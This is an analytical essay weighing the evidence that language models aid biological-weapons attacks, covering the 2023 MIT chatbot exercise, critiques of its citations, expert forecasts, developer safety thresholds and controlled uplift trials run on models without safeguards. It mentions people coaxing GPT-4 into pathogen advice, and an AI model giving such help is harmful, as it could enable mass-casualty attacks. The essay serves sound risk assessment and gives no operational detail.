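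The federal measures of 2023 caused little of the loss that worried Titus, but some of the proposals in the early papers would have gone further. Soice and colleagues wanted developers to remove the most dangerous publications from their training data, which they estimated at under 1% of the papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. They accepted that models would then be less useful to scientists in the affected fields, but described the models' contributions to those fields as distant and theoretical. Titus considered those contributions a large part of what society stood to lose. Gopal and colleagues wanted developers who release a model's weights to be liable for any catastrophe the model contributes to, and to carry compulsory insurance. Measures like these need stronger evidence than an order to run tests does, because they would burden developers and scientists even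 if the danger turned out not to be real.

### How several citations can rest on one exercise

The sharpest version of the case is an essay called *Propaganda or Science*, published online in autumn 2023. The essay followed up every citation about biological risk in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a well-regarded policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The policy paper argues that some future models may be too dangerous to release with their weights, and gives biological weapons as one reason.

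The author judged each source by asking whether people could get the same information about as easily elsewhere, and whether a lack of information is what prevents attacks. The policy paper acknowledged that the comparison with the internet mattered, but relied on its citations to show that LLMs would be more useful.

Those citations turned out to be weak. Some covered general abilities of AI models and had little to do with weapons. Others led to statements from Anthropic, which the author considered the best evidence, but Anthropic had not published the data behind them. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 was cited for the claim that models reduce the need for expertise, but the cited passage concerned compounds that were already public. That left two papers that looked academic, the exercise by Soice and colleagues and a paper in which Sandbrink reported no experiment and openly called the risks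 speculative.

Sandbrink's paper drew on the MIT exercise for one of its points about LLMs, as did a statement from a biosecurity meeting that the policy paper also cited. The policy paper itself cited the exercise twice. A reader checking the footnotes would see several works by different people that seemed to agree, but the only experiment with human participants behind them was that one-hour classroom exercise.

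If a study's result is twice as likely when chatbots give real uplift as when they don't, that study doubles the odds that the uplift is real. Three independent studies like it multiply the odds by eight, but three papers that all cite the same study still only double them.

The MIT exercise falls short of even that. The students would have found much the same information whether or not a search engine could have provided it just as quickly, so the result hardly changes the odds of uplift. The exercise did rule out the reassuring possibility that the chatbots would refuse or talk nonsense. A complete failure by the chatbots would have been good news, so the essay's author went slightly too far in claiming that none of the cited public research could have favoured open models.

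Readers found a bigger weakness in the essay, which presented the policy paper as a call to ban powerful open models. The paper did not recommend banning existing models or, according to a footnote, claim that they were already too risky. Evidence about 2023 chatbots cannot settle an argument about later models. Even so, one of the first critics to reply agreed that published work lacked the controlled experiments and that some of its claims were sloppy.

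The word "propaganda" is harder to defend. The author pointed out that one foundation, Open Philanthropy, had funded much of this work, and suspected that it wanted citations for a conclusion it had already reached. Gopal and colleagues acknowledge its funding. But a foundation sincerely worried about a danger would also fund research on it, so the funding fits both explanations. The researchers were also more candid than the accusation implies, since Sandbrink hedged and Soice and colleagues described the limits of their work. Much of the exaggeration came from people who cited the papers.

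### What Peppin and colleagues still claim

Peppin and colleagues made the academic version of the argument in a December 2024 preprint. They examined two ways AI might increase the risk: LLMs could help people find information and plan, and biological design tools could help people create something more harmful. For each, they asked whether anyone had soundly explained how the help would lead to an attack, and whether anyone had tested that explanation well.

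Peppin and colleagues found four studies of LLMs: the MIT exercise, the RAND and OpenAI comparisons, and a test by Anthropic. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but gave too few details to tell whether the difference was significant. Peppin and colleagues argued that even if LLMs did improve access to information, this is an early stage of the risk chain, and they knew of no empirical study that connected it to the later stages.

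They thought design tools were too unreliable, lacked too much data and required too much expertise to help anyone except states and other sophisticated users. They recommended that researchers study the whole risk chain and pay more attention to models built or adapted for biology, and that policymakers avoid requiring tests that lack a clear account of the risk. They also cited the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a US government advisory body, which concluded in January 2024 that LLMs did not significantly increase the risk at that time. Titus sat on the commission, so its conclusion and his testimony are not entirely independent.

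The latest version, published at a conference in June 2025, keeps all the main claims. Peppin and colleagues still describe biological harm from AI as "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", but call it irresponsible to dismiss the possibility. They added newer reports by OpenAI that its "deep research" system could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and by Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was beginning to match or exceed people on several biology tests.

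But Peppin and colleagues' table of studies with human participants still listed the same four as the preprint, and the newest model they name is Claude 3, from early 2024. Their 2025 conclusion about "current" LLMs therefore rested on experiments with models that were at least a year old. It is much more convincing as a judgment on what policymakers knew in 2023 than as reassurance about the models of 2025.

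The review also handles its null results loosely. The table's heading states that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase, but the table lists the significance of the Claude 3 result as unclear. From these results, the review concludes that LLMs do not "meaningfully" raise the risk, which is a stronger claim than a null result can support. Gryphon Scientific was involved in all three internet comparisons, so they are less independent than studies by three separate teams would be, although each had its own participants and data. The essay's author raised questions about funding, and similar questions could be raised about the review, since four of its thirteen authors worked at Cohere or Mistral AI, which develop LLMs.

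Peppin and colleagues open their conclusion with Carl Sagan's line that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Much of the disagreement depends on which claim they mean. It would be unremarkable if tutoring by a chatbot helped beginners learn biology faster, but the claim that chatbots will soon let many untrained people kill on a huge scale is extraordinary, and nothing published in 2023 came close to establishing it.

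### Did the early papers claim to measure uplift?

Defenders of the early work reply that critics fault it for not showing something it never set out to show. Gopal and colleagues anticipated the objection that the information is already on the internet. They claimed only that LLMs make it easier to find and understand, and that people are more likely to attempt something that looks easy. A reader of the forum post similarly argued that small inconveniences can deter people even when the information is freely available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a modest version of this claim, that general-purpose AI lets novices find relevant information and put it in context faster than they could with internet searches alone.

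This is a fair defence of Gopal and colleagues' honesty, but it does not make their exercise more informative. The researchers could have measured ease by giving half of the participants a search engine and no model, then comparing how far each group got and how achievable the task seemed to them afterwards. *Propaganda or Science* added that the same reasoning would have condemned search engines, which also saved people a lot of reading in libraries. Justifying restrictions on LLMs in particular requires showing that the extra ease is large or that it affects the people who pose a threat.

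The reply works less well for Soice and colleagues, who predict in their abstract that LLMs will make pandemic agents widely accessible. That is a claim about what LLMs change, even though the word "uplift" never appears in the paper.

Gopal and colleagues were also writing mainly about future models. They said that openly releasing existing models arguably did not yet do more harm than good, but they expected that to change with later models. On this reading, the exercise was an illustration, and the argument rested mainly on a forecast.

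### Evidence that outsiders cannot inspect

A second defence is that the best evidence may have existed but stayed private for good reason. Gopal and colleagues left out their detailed chat logs and blanked out the key items on their checklist because publishing them might have helped an attacker. Urbina's team also withheld operational details.

Secrecy of this kind explains why transcripts are missing, but not why control groups are. A researcher can publish the number of participants, how they were assigned, how long they had, how the scoring worked and the average score of each group without revealing any dangerous answers. RAND and OpenAI did roughly that in early 2024. Gopal and colleagues themselves published the size and length of their exercise but withheld the logs. Some results are harder to publish safely, because a detailed breakdown could show attackers where a model is most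 useful, and clear proof of large uplift might encourage some of them to try. In those cases researchers could publish the design and one overall result and keep the breakdown private.

Officials also heard things that the public did not. Urbina's team briefed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, though it had also published its main finding. Amodei told the Senate that Anthropic had briefed officials too, but the public knows how they reacted only through the company. Such reactions are weak evidence of a study's quality, because people can be alarmed by a fluent, expert-sounding answer even when the same information is easy to find with a web search.

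The known facts about the private evidence do not suggest that it included a decisive controlled result. Titus had asked many of the testers and heard of none. The commission on biotechnology reached a reassuring conclusion within months of those briefings, although it is unclear what evidence the commission had seen. If any official had strong evidence of uplift in 2023, it had not persuaded everyone in government working on the subject.

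Private evidence should still count. Governments routinely act on classified intelligence, and a developer can test versions of a model that no outsider has used. How much the evidence should count depends on who has checked it and what it is supposed to justify. A company's own summary is weak support, because the company chose the tests, interpreted the results and has a commercial interest in the rules that follow. Its findings become far more credible once independent specialists with access to the full data have examined the design and can say publicly whether there was a control group and how large the difference was. Gopal and colleagues offered their logs to readers with "legitimate interests", but they decided who qualified. The testing institutes that Britain and the United States set up after Bletchley were better placed to review such evidence.

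The evidence a measure needs also depends on what the measure does. A private warning can justify requiring tests or studies, as most of the biological provisions in Biden's order did, because such requirements impose little burden and officials can reverse them. Permanent limits on open models or on what scientists may ask would burden people who cannot check the reasons for them. In 2023, neither the published studies nor anything known about the private ones was strong enough to justify such limits.

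## The view that forecasts justified acting early

People who defend the early measures can accept most of the criticism of the 2023 studies, because their argument is about models that did not exist yet. Laws and testing programmes take years to prepare, so officials who wanted them ready for the models of 2026 had to start in 2023, when they had a forecast but no results. Amodei (2023) gave the Senate the fullest version of that forecast in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*.

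### Amodei's forecast step by step

His argument has four steps:

1. Some steps in using biology to cause harm require specialised expertise and knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks.
2. The models of mid-2023 could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably".
3. AI was improving quickly and predictably.
4. If the trend continued, there was a substantial risk that models would be able to fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years, unless someone put safeguards in place.

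He concluded that Congress should make policy for the AI of two to three years later.

Amodei gave numbers only for the third step. He roughly measured a model's power by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, he said, while chip speed doubled every one to two years and algorithms became about twice as efficient each year. Together, these rates give growth of almost sixfold a year at the low end and twentyfold at the high end. After two to three years, models would be between 32 and 8,000 times as powerful by this measure.

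Those figures measure the resources that go into training, and a model with 400 times the resources is not 400 times better at biology. Amodei did not say how many of the difficult steps models could fill in at any given date, or how often their answers were right. Without at least two such measurements, nobody outside Anthropic could check the extrapolation from "some steps" to "all steps". He also assumed that a lack of knowledge holds attackers back. The Washington Times (2023) quotes him as telling the senators that the need for such knowledge was one of the things keeping people safe from attacks.

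The condition about safeguards makes the forecast harder to score. Companies did add safeguards, so a few years without an attack would not prove him wrong. A fairer check is whether models help novices when the safeguards are off or fail. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* reports that, twenty months after the hearing, novices with the company's newest model did somewhat better in a small controlled study than novices without a model. Even the best plan from the group with the model contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

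### What Anthropic disclosed about its study

Amodei described the six-month study behind his second step only "at a very coarse level" and offered senators private briefings. Anthropic published a little more detail the next day in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours testing a model through a private interface that lacked the public version's safety monitoring. They found that it could sometimes provide accurate, detailed knowledge at an expert level, though this was infrequent in most, but not all, of the areas they studied. Larger models also seemed more capable, and this observation is the only published link between the study and Amodei's growth rates.

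Anthropic judged that a model without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than with the internet alone, and make some tasks possible that otherwise would not be. It described both effects as "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". It still wanted to run an experiment comparing the model with a search engine, so these claims rested on expert judgement rather than measurement.

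The company called its detailed findings highly sensitive. It did not publish the number of experts, the areas they tested, the scores or the error rates.

The study was still more serious than the classroom exercise at MIT, because its testers were specialists and had far more time. It also supported a modest claim about the models of the time. If their effects in 2023 were small, a null result a few months later would not contradict Amodei's warning, which was about models two to three years away.

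### The argument from lead time

The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, testified at the same hearing. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he wrote that AI might match human abilities in anywhere from a few years to a couple of decades. He was particularly worried that it might take less than five years, because scientists, regulators and international bodies would probably need much longer than that to reduce the dangers. He urged the senators not to wait for a crisis.

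Bengio was writing about AI in general. His biological example was that non-experts had coaxed GPT-4 into giving advice on designing pandemic-grade pathogens, but the MIT exercise he linked to had shown less than that. His argument about time doesn't depend on this example. If protection takes longer to build than the danger takes to arrive, people have to start building before they can prove the danger. This matters most when the harm would be very large and irreversible, and when the proof might be an attack.

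Events since the hearing support the claim that preparation is slow, at least for laws. California enacted SB 53 twenty-six months after the hearing, and New York's law takes effect almost three and a half years after it. Even the study that Biden ordered from the National Academies took more than sixteen months. A legislature that started work on the day Amodei spoke could easily have taken longer than the period he forecast.

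Companies can act much faster than governments. Anthropic had already changed its training and added filters to its public model by the time it described the study. The argument that policy needs lead time is therefore stronger for laws and testing institutes than for safeguards that a developer can add within months. It is also stronger for tests than for restrictions, because a good trial can provide proof before any attack happens. To do that, someone must fund the trial and recruit the participants beforehand.

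### Acting now or waiting: an example

A simple calculation shows what the argument needs. All the numbers in it are illustrative. Suppose that:

- there is a 10% chance that, two years from now, models will become able to help attackers substantially;
- if they do, the yearly chance of a major attack rises by one percentage point;
- a major attack does $1 trillion of damage;
- safeguards take two years to prepare and remove half of the added risk;
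- preparing them now costs $200 million more than waiting for proof.

A government that starts now will have safeguards ready when the danger arrives, while one that waits for proof will be unprotected for two years, even if the proof comes on the first day of danger. The expected loss from those two years is 10% × 1% × 2 × $1 trillion × ½, or $1 billion, which is five times the cost of starting early.

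| What changes | Expected loss avoided by acting now | Extra cost of acting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1 billion | $200 million | Act now |
| The chance of dangerous models is 3%, not 10% | $300 million | $200 million | Act now |
| Safeguards take six months to prepare, not two years | $250 million | $200 million | Act now, narrowly |
| The yearly chance of an attack rises by 0.01 points, not 1 | $10 million | $200 million | Wait |
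| The measure is a costly limit on models or research | $1 billion | $5 billion | Wait |

Whether a cheap measure is worth taking depends mainly on how much AI adds to the chance of an attack. The benefit is the product of several factors, so halving any of them halves it, but people disagree about some far more than others. Reasonable estimates of preparation time might differ by a factor of four. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 experts and practised forecasters for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The question covered both accidents and attacks, with or without AI, but the part that AI adds is presumably no easier to estimate.

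With the other numbers unchanged, starting early is worthwhile only if AI would raise the yearly chance of an attack by more than 0.2 percentage points. Amodei's growth rates are relevant to whether dangerous models will arrive, but they provide almost no evidence of how much AI would raise the chance of an attack.

The example understates the risk of waiting because it assumes that proof comes as soon as the danger does. If nobody runs good trials, the unprotected period could last much longer and end with the attack that the safeguards were meant to prevent.

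### Which rules can come before the evidence

Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, which calls the choice between acting and waiting the "evidence dilemma". Models improve quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

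One way to ease the dilemma is to begin with measures that produce evidence. This idea is central to a dispute between two groups of AI researchers. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen colleagues argued that "highly committal" policies should require a high standard of evidence for the risks they address. They wanted research on marginal risk, which for biological weapons means uplift. All seventeen, with three more co-authors, returned to the subject in *Science* in 2025.

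Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) made that reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their models, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to make developers register models, report on their risks, give independent assessors access and disclose incidents. They list fifteen such process goals. By their count in February 2025, the United States and Britain had each fully met only one, by setting up a government institute.

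They also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics, and point out that five of Bommasani's sixteen co-authors, including Meta's vice president for AI research, had company ties that the article did not disclose. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but the tobacco comparison fits biological risk poorly. By the mid-1960s researchers had strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, whereas in 2023 nobody had published a controlled test of uplift. Their example of the ozone layer fits better, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction gave them a reason to look for it.

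The two groups disagree less than this suggests. Bommasani's group set its high standard for policies that are hard to reverse, and also wanted more testing and incident reporting. The main difference is that Casper and colleagues want governments to compel developers to produce the evidence, and they complain that Bommasani's group gave regulators no particular role.

The case for process rules covers most of the biological provisions in Biden's order, as well as SB 53. Amodei went further and wanted to require new models to pass safety tests before release, accepting that this might slow AI development substantially. A test that can block a release limits what a developer may do, so the case for process rules does not cover it. The case also does not cover limits on open-weight models.

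Process rules also might not produce the missing evidence if companies can choose weaker methods, as the EU's code of practice lets them. Casper and colleagues designed their fifteen goals to apply to any risk, so their argument supports testing AI models but gives no reason to make biology a high priority. Amodei did give a reason, which was that misuse of biology, computer systems and radiological materials combined severe harm with little time to prepare. Whether that is true of biology depends on forecasts about it.

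### What experts forecast in 2025

Two years after the hearing, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, published *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). The study surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. More than half of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory work. Participants in both groups estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people, then estimated it again assuming AI had reached a stated level of ability.

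The table gives the median expert's answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a particular live virus | 1.25% |
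| The same, with safeguards on models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Most of the experts expected AI to reach these abilities between 2030 and 2040, and the median respondent thought it would not match the virologists until after 2030. FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then gave the test to OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had matched the virologists by April 2025.

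This is good evidence for part of the lead-time argument. A government that waited for most specialists to agree that this ability was close would have started years too late. Amodei, who had expected rapid progress, was closer to the truth on this test than the median respondent.

The 1.5% figure is an opinion about a hypothetical case, so it does not show that the real risk rose to that level in April 2025. Respondents who expected the result after 2030 may have taken an early pass as a sign that AI was advancing quickly in every other way too. The experts also gave a slightly higher risk for a model that passes a written test than for one that enables half of non-experts to make a virus, although making a virus is much closer to an attack. Their answers are therefore more reliable evidence of the direction of the change in risk than of its size.

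The safeguards in the last row combined protections against misuse and checks on DNA orders with a requirement to keep the weights of the most advanced models closed. The forecast that safeguards could bring the risk almost back to its starting point therefore depended on a burdensome substantive rule as well as less burdensome measures.

Forecasters have also erred in the opposite direction. Parry and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of ActiveSite's laboratory trial. Their median forecast was that 27% of novices with LLMs would complete all three core tasks, but only 5.2% did. For novices with only the internet, they predicted 12% and the result was 6.6%. Virologists overestimated the most. After learning the results, 65 of the 77 answered again, and their median estimate of the probability of a major outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. FRI's respondents had thus overestimated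 how much LLMs would help in practice, even though they had expected high test scores to come later than they did.

### A trend in ability is not a trend in attacks

Critics object that even an accurate forecast of what models can do doesn't show what people will do with them. Peppin and colleagues noted that, besides a lack of empirical studies, there was no detailed theoretical model of how better access to information leads to attacks. The venture capitalist Martin Casado, whom Casper and colleagues quote, wanted policymakers to keep to existing rules until they understood the marginal risks of AI.

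Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to supply such a model for attacks by individuals and groups of up to five. He combined estimates of how many people might try, how many could succeed and how bad an epidemic might be. He concluded that if AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a dangerous virus, and also helped with planning, the yearly chance of such attackers causing an epidemic would rise from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). Eleven reviewers gave medians of 0.1% before the change and 0.6% after it.

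Righetti estimates a rise of about 0.85 percentage points, close to the one point in the example above. He values the added deaths at about $100 billion a year, ten times the yearly loss in the example. At that value, even the $5 billion limits would be worth adopting early. But his estimate does not independently support the survey by Williams and colleagues, since he co-wrote that survey and FRI helped run his own. Both also rely largely on judgement, because there are too few past attacks to base estimates on.

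Defenders can reply to the objection that the link between ability and attacks only has to be loose. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters what would happen to the risk if a future trial found that novices with LLMs succeeded five times as often as those without. The median estimate of annual risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so the forecasters expected most of the gain in skill not to turn into outbreaks. Yet an extra 0.4 percentage points of annual risk would still justify a cheap measure in the example. This reply works only if some such estimate is roughly right, because if a conceivable catastrophe were enough, the same argument would justify early action against any danger someone could describe.

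### Earlier forecasts of bioterrorism

Forecasts of this kind have a poor record. In a 2005 survey for Senator Richard Lugar, which Righetti cites, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. In December 2008, *World at Risk*, the report of a commission set up by Congress and led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent, warned that unless the world acted decisively, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013, and that a biological weapon was more likely than a nuclear one. Terrorists did not kill large numbers of people with such a weapon in either period.

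Careful forecasters could still have missed twice, since an event with a 50% chance fails to happen half the time. If both 50% forecasts were right, there was a 25% chance that the event would not happen in either period. A forecaster who put the chance at 5% each time would have put the chance of that outcome at about 90%. The outcome therefore favours the 5% forecasts by about 3.6 to 1, which is enough to lower confidence in expert alarm but not to dismiss it.

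Defenders can also point out that the commission attached a condition to its warning, similar to Amodei's. If governments acted on the warning, the quiet years might show that it worked. A sceptic can equally call those years evidence of a false alarm, and counting attacks cannot settle who is right.

The failures of older forecasts count less against Amodei's, because he predicted that many more people might become able to carry out an attack, not that one would happen by a certain date. Researchers can test much of this prediction by giving novices a model and safe substitute tasks. They cannot test in the same way how many of those people would try an attack, so on that point the case for acting early relies on the same kind of judgement as the forecasts of 2005 and 2008.

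## The view that later results proved the early attention right

The earliest date in Amodei's forecast was July 2025, two years after the hearing. By the end of that month, a language model had outscored nearly all the expert virologists who took a difficult test in their own field. Anthropic and OpenAI had also put stronger safeguards on new models because of what those models might be able to do with biology. People who think the early attention was right can therefore argue that the warnings came true, without having to defend the studies of 2023.

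### A test that specialists find hard

SecureBio released the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025. Each of its 322 questions describes a laboratory situation, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, which tracks models' scores, the test covers knowledge that matters for competent laboratory work and is hard to find by searching the web. Amodei's warning was about this kind of knowledge.

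The experts averaged just 22.1%, even though they answered questions only in their own sub-areas of virology and could use the internet (Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI). Strict marking is one reason for the low score. Each question lists several statements, and a person or model gets credit only for selecting every true one and no false ones. A moderate gap in knowledge can therefore produce a large gap in scores. On a question with five statements, for example, someone who judges each one correctly 74% of the time would score 22%, while someone who does so 89.5% of the time would score 57%.

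According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the expert virologists, which at first shocked the SecureBio team. Jasper Götting, one of its researchers, came to think that people call such knowledge tacit because they need years of experience to connect so many scattered facts and hold them in mind, while a model does not.

Scores have kept rising. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 48% in late 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 57.4% in April 2026, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's tests. Anthropic had already called the test saturated in May 2025, because even its previous model had beaten the expert average. It was still using the test a year later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model and the tests it has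 run on it.)

Ho and Berg consider this test much more informative than older benchmarks, some of which resemble science quizzes. But they argue that only a low score would be easy to interpret, because a model that does badly probably adds little risk, while one that does well might still fail to help anyone with the complications of real work. The results refute the claim that models can only repeat textbook facts, but like those of other question benchmarks, they do not measure uplift.

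### From answering questions to helping people

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments create a false sense of security by relying too heavily on the idea of tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that is hard to put into words. Their main example was a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. From cases like this, they identified what makes a technical project succeed and argued that a language model can put it into words.

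Brent and McKelvey then talked with three 2024 models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. They judged that the models gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus, and concluded that models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon. They released a first version of the paper in June 2025, six months before RAND published it.

Nobody carried out the instructions and there was no control group, so the design is closer to the 2023 demonstrations than to RAND's own comparison of January 2024. The bomb-maker is also a selected case, because people who try something similar and fail rarely become case studies. Brent and McKelvey may still be right that experts overrate tacit knowledge, but their conversations cannot establish it.

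Britain's testing institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, published better evidence in December 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. Models first beat biologists with PhDs on the institute's open-ended biology questions in early 2024. On questions about troubleshooting biology experiments, experts scored 44%, and by the time of the report the best models scored roughly 84%, almost 90% higher in relative terms.

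Its most important biological result comes from comparing non-experts who used an AI model with non-experts who used the internet alone to write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for a virology task. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high in the group with a model. The confidence interval was 2.8 to 7.9, and even the low end is a large effect.

This ratio is compatible with different success rates. If 10% of the internet group wrote a feasible protocol, the AI group's rate would be about 34%, and if 40% did, it would be about 76%. Either would be real uplift on a planning task, of a kind that nobody had shown in 2023.

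The institute also reported that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The link between use and success is weaker evidence, because keen or careful participants may ask more questions and also do better work. The institute said it hoped to publish more of these results later. It also cautioned in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" for a model to match the laboratory support a researcher with a PhD can give.

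### Safeguards for a danger that developers could not rule out

Anthropic's safety policy sorted protections into AI Safety Levels (ASL). The company had to apply the stronger ASL-3 safeguards to a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. It also had to apply them if it could not establish that a model was far enough below that threshold.

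In May 2025, Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4 before it had determined whether the model required them, according to the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It added systems that monitor conversations and block a narrow class of dangerous answers, along with more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. It might remove or adjust these protections if later tests showed that the model had not crossed the threshold for requiring them. Anthropic wrote that it had begun preparing while its best model was still below that threshold because it expected later models to come closer.

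This was a precautionary threshold decision, meaning that the developer added safeguards because it could not rule out a dangerous capability, not because it had shown one. OpenAI did the same in July when it treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks, as "High" for biological and chemical risk. It said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In December, it described a newer model, GPT-5.2, as "on the cusp" of giving such help, Transformer reported. If the newer model was only on the cusp, the July rating cannot have meant that the older system could already give that help.

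People who cite the 2025 decisions as proof that models had become dangerous are claiming more than the developers did. Anthropic used firmer wording in February 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.6 with ASL-3 protections based on the model's "demonstrated capabilities", but Transformer noted that the company was still unsure how its test results translated into real-world uplift.

### Plans that improved but still failed

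Anthropic did have trials with control groups, and the table gives the results for three models. The first trial asked for a complete plan to acquire a biological weapon, while the figures for the other two models come from writing a protocol for a virus, so the rows do not form a single trend.

| Model | Participants | Comparison group | Score | Errors that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Contractors, 8 to 10 per group, up to two days | Basic internet resources | 63% against 25%, or 2.53 times as high | Critical failures by every participant |
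| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Biologists with PhD-level training | Internet only | 1.97 times as high | 5.6 critical failures on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Biologists with PhD-level training | Internet only | 64% against 37%, or 1.7 times as high | 4.3 critical failures on average, and no complete protocol |

The participants with AI used a version of Opus 4 without its safeguards, so refusals did not hold them back. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. Anthropic gave each average a margin of 13 points but did not explain in the text what the margin represented. Even if it was the standard error, the least favourable reading, the 38-point gap would be about twice its own standard error, which is roughly the usual cut-off for statistical significance. The difference is therefore unlikely to be pure chance, though its size is very uncertain.

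Anthropic had judged that risk would stay acceptable if the model made scores no more than 2.8 times as high, and would rise significantly at five times. Opus 4's result was 2.53, below the lower limit. The company added the protections anyway, because the result was close and other tests were more concerning. Deloitte's experts saw substantially more risk in some parts of the work, and the model passed Anthropic's upper threshold on one of two long virology tasks. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than the previous model and well short of the 27 that would have worried the company.

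Ho and Berg found the upper limit puzzling because five times the control group's 25% is 125%, which would be impossible if the maximum score was 100%. Anthropic listed an alternative upper limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but it did not publish the marking scheme, and outsiders cannot tell how either limit relates to real danger.

The results for Mythos Preview show more clearly how a model can help a great deal while its users still fail. *Claude Mythos Preview*, an anonymous wiki page and so a weak source, reports that participants averaged 11.6 critical failures with only the internet and 4.3 with the model. If failures occurred independently, someone who averages 4.3 would produce a flawless protocol about once in 74 attempts, and someone who averages 11.6 about once in 109,000. This is only a rough illustration, because some people are much better than others and so real failures are not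 independent. Still, a large drop in errors can matter before anyone in a small trial succeeds.

The fall to 4.3 was also not steady. People using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, more than the 5.6 among people using the older Opus 4.5. With groups this small, differences of one or two failures between models may mean little.

### Known weapons and new ones

In 2026 Anthropic changed its policy and stopped using safety levels as thresholds. It now asks two separate questions about chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 is whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage, and use them. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19, and more capable users, such as a team of experts with moderate resources.

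Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos Preview that it was hard to be sure whether a model had passed CB-1. The company found that Mythos Preview could give specific, useful information and might save even experts substantial time, so it applied strong safeguards without settling the question. It concluded that the model had not passed CB-2. The model was good at combining published findings, but it over-engineered its designs and was poor at telling workable plans from unworkable ones. In a second trial, biologists with PhDs tried to construct catastrophic scenarios. According to *CB Threat Models*, experts judged that no plan both benefited greatly from the model's help and was credible to carry out.

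Amodei's early concern that many more people would become able to carry out attacks fits CB-1, and Anthropic was uncertain whether its model had reached that threshold. Matheny's warning in March 2023 about pathogens worse than natural ones is closer to CB-2, which Anthropic says its model did not reach. These results do not confirm Matheny's warning, but it could still prove right because he gave no date.

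Anthropic also admitted that its CB-2 wording was too loose. On a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already give expert teams "significant help" by making them more productive. The company said it had meant something much larger, like constant access to a world-leading expert, and that it would probably revise the policy. The clarification is sensible, but it shows how much the result depends on the developer's reading of its own rule.

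### Who ran the tests, and what the tests left out

In June 2025, Ho and Berg compared the biological tests that eight AI companies ran on their models. Question benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg found no published biological tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. A month later, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed an uplift trial for only one of seven companies, Anthropic. Ho and Berg mention an earlier trial by Meta, so the institute presumably counted only trials of newer models.

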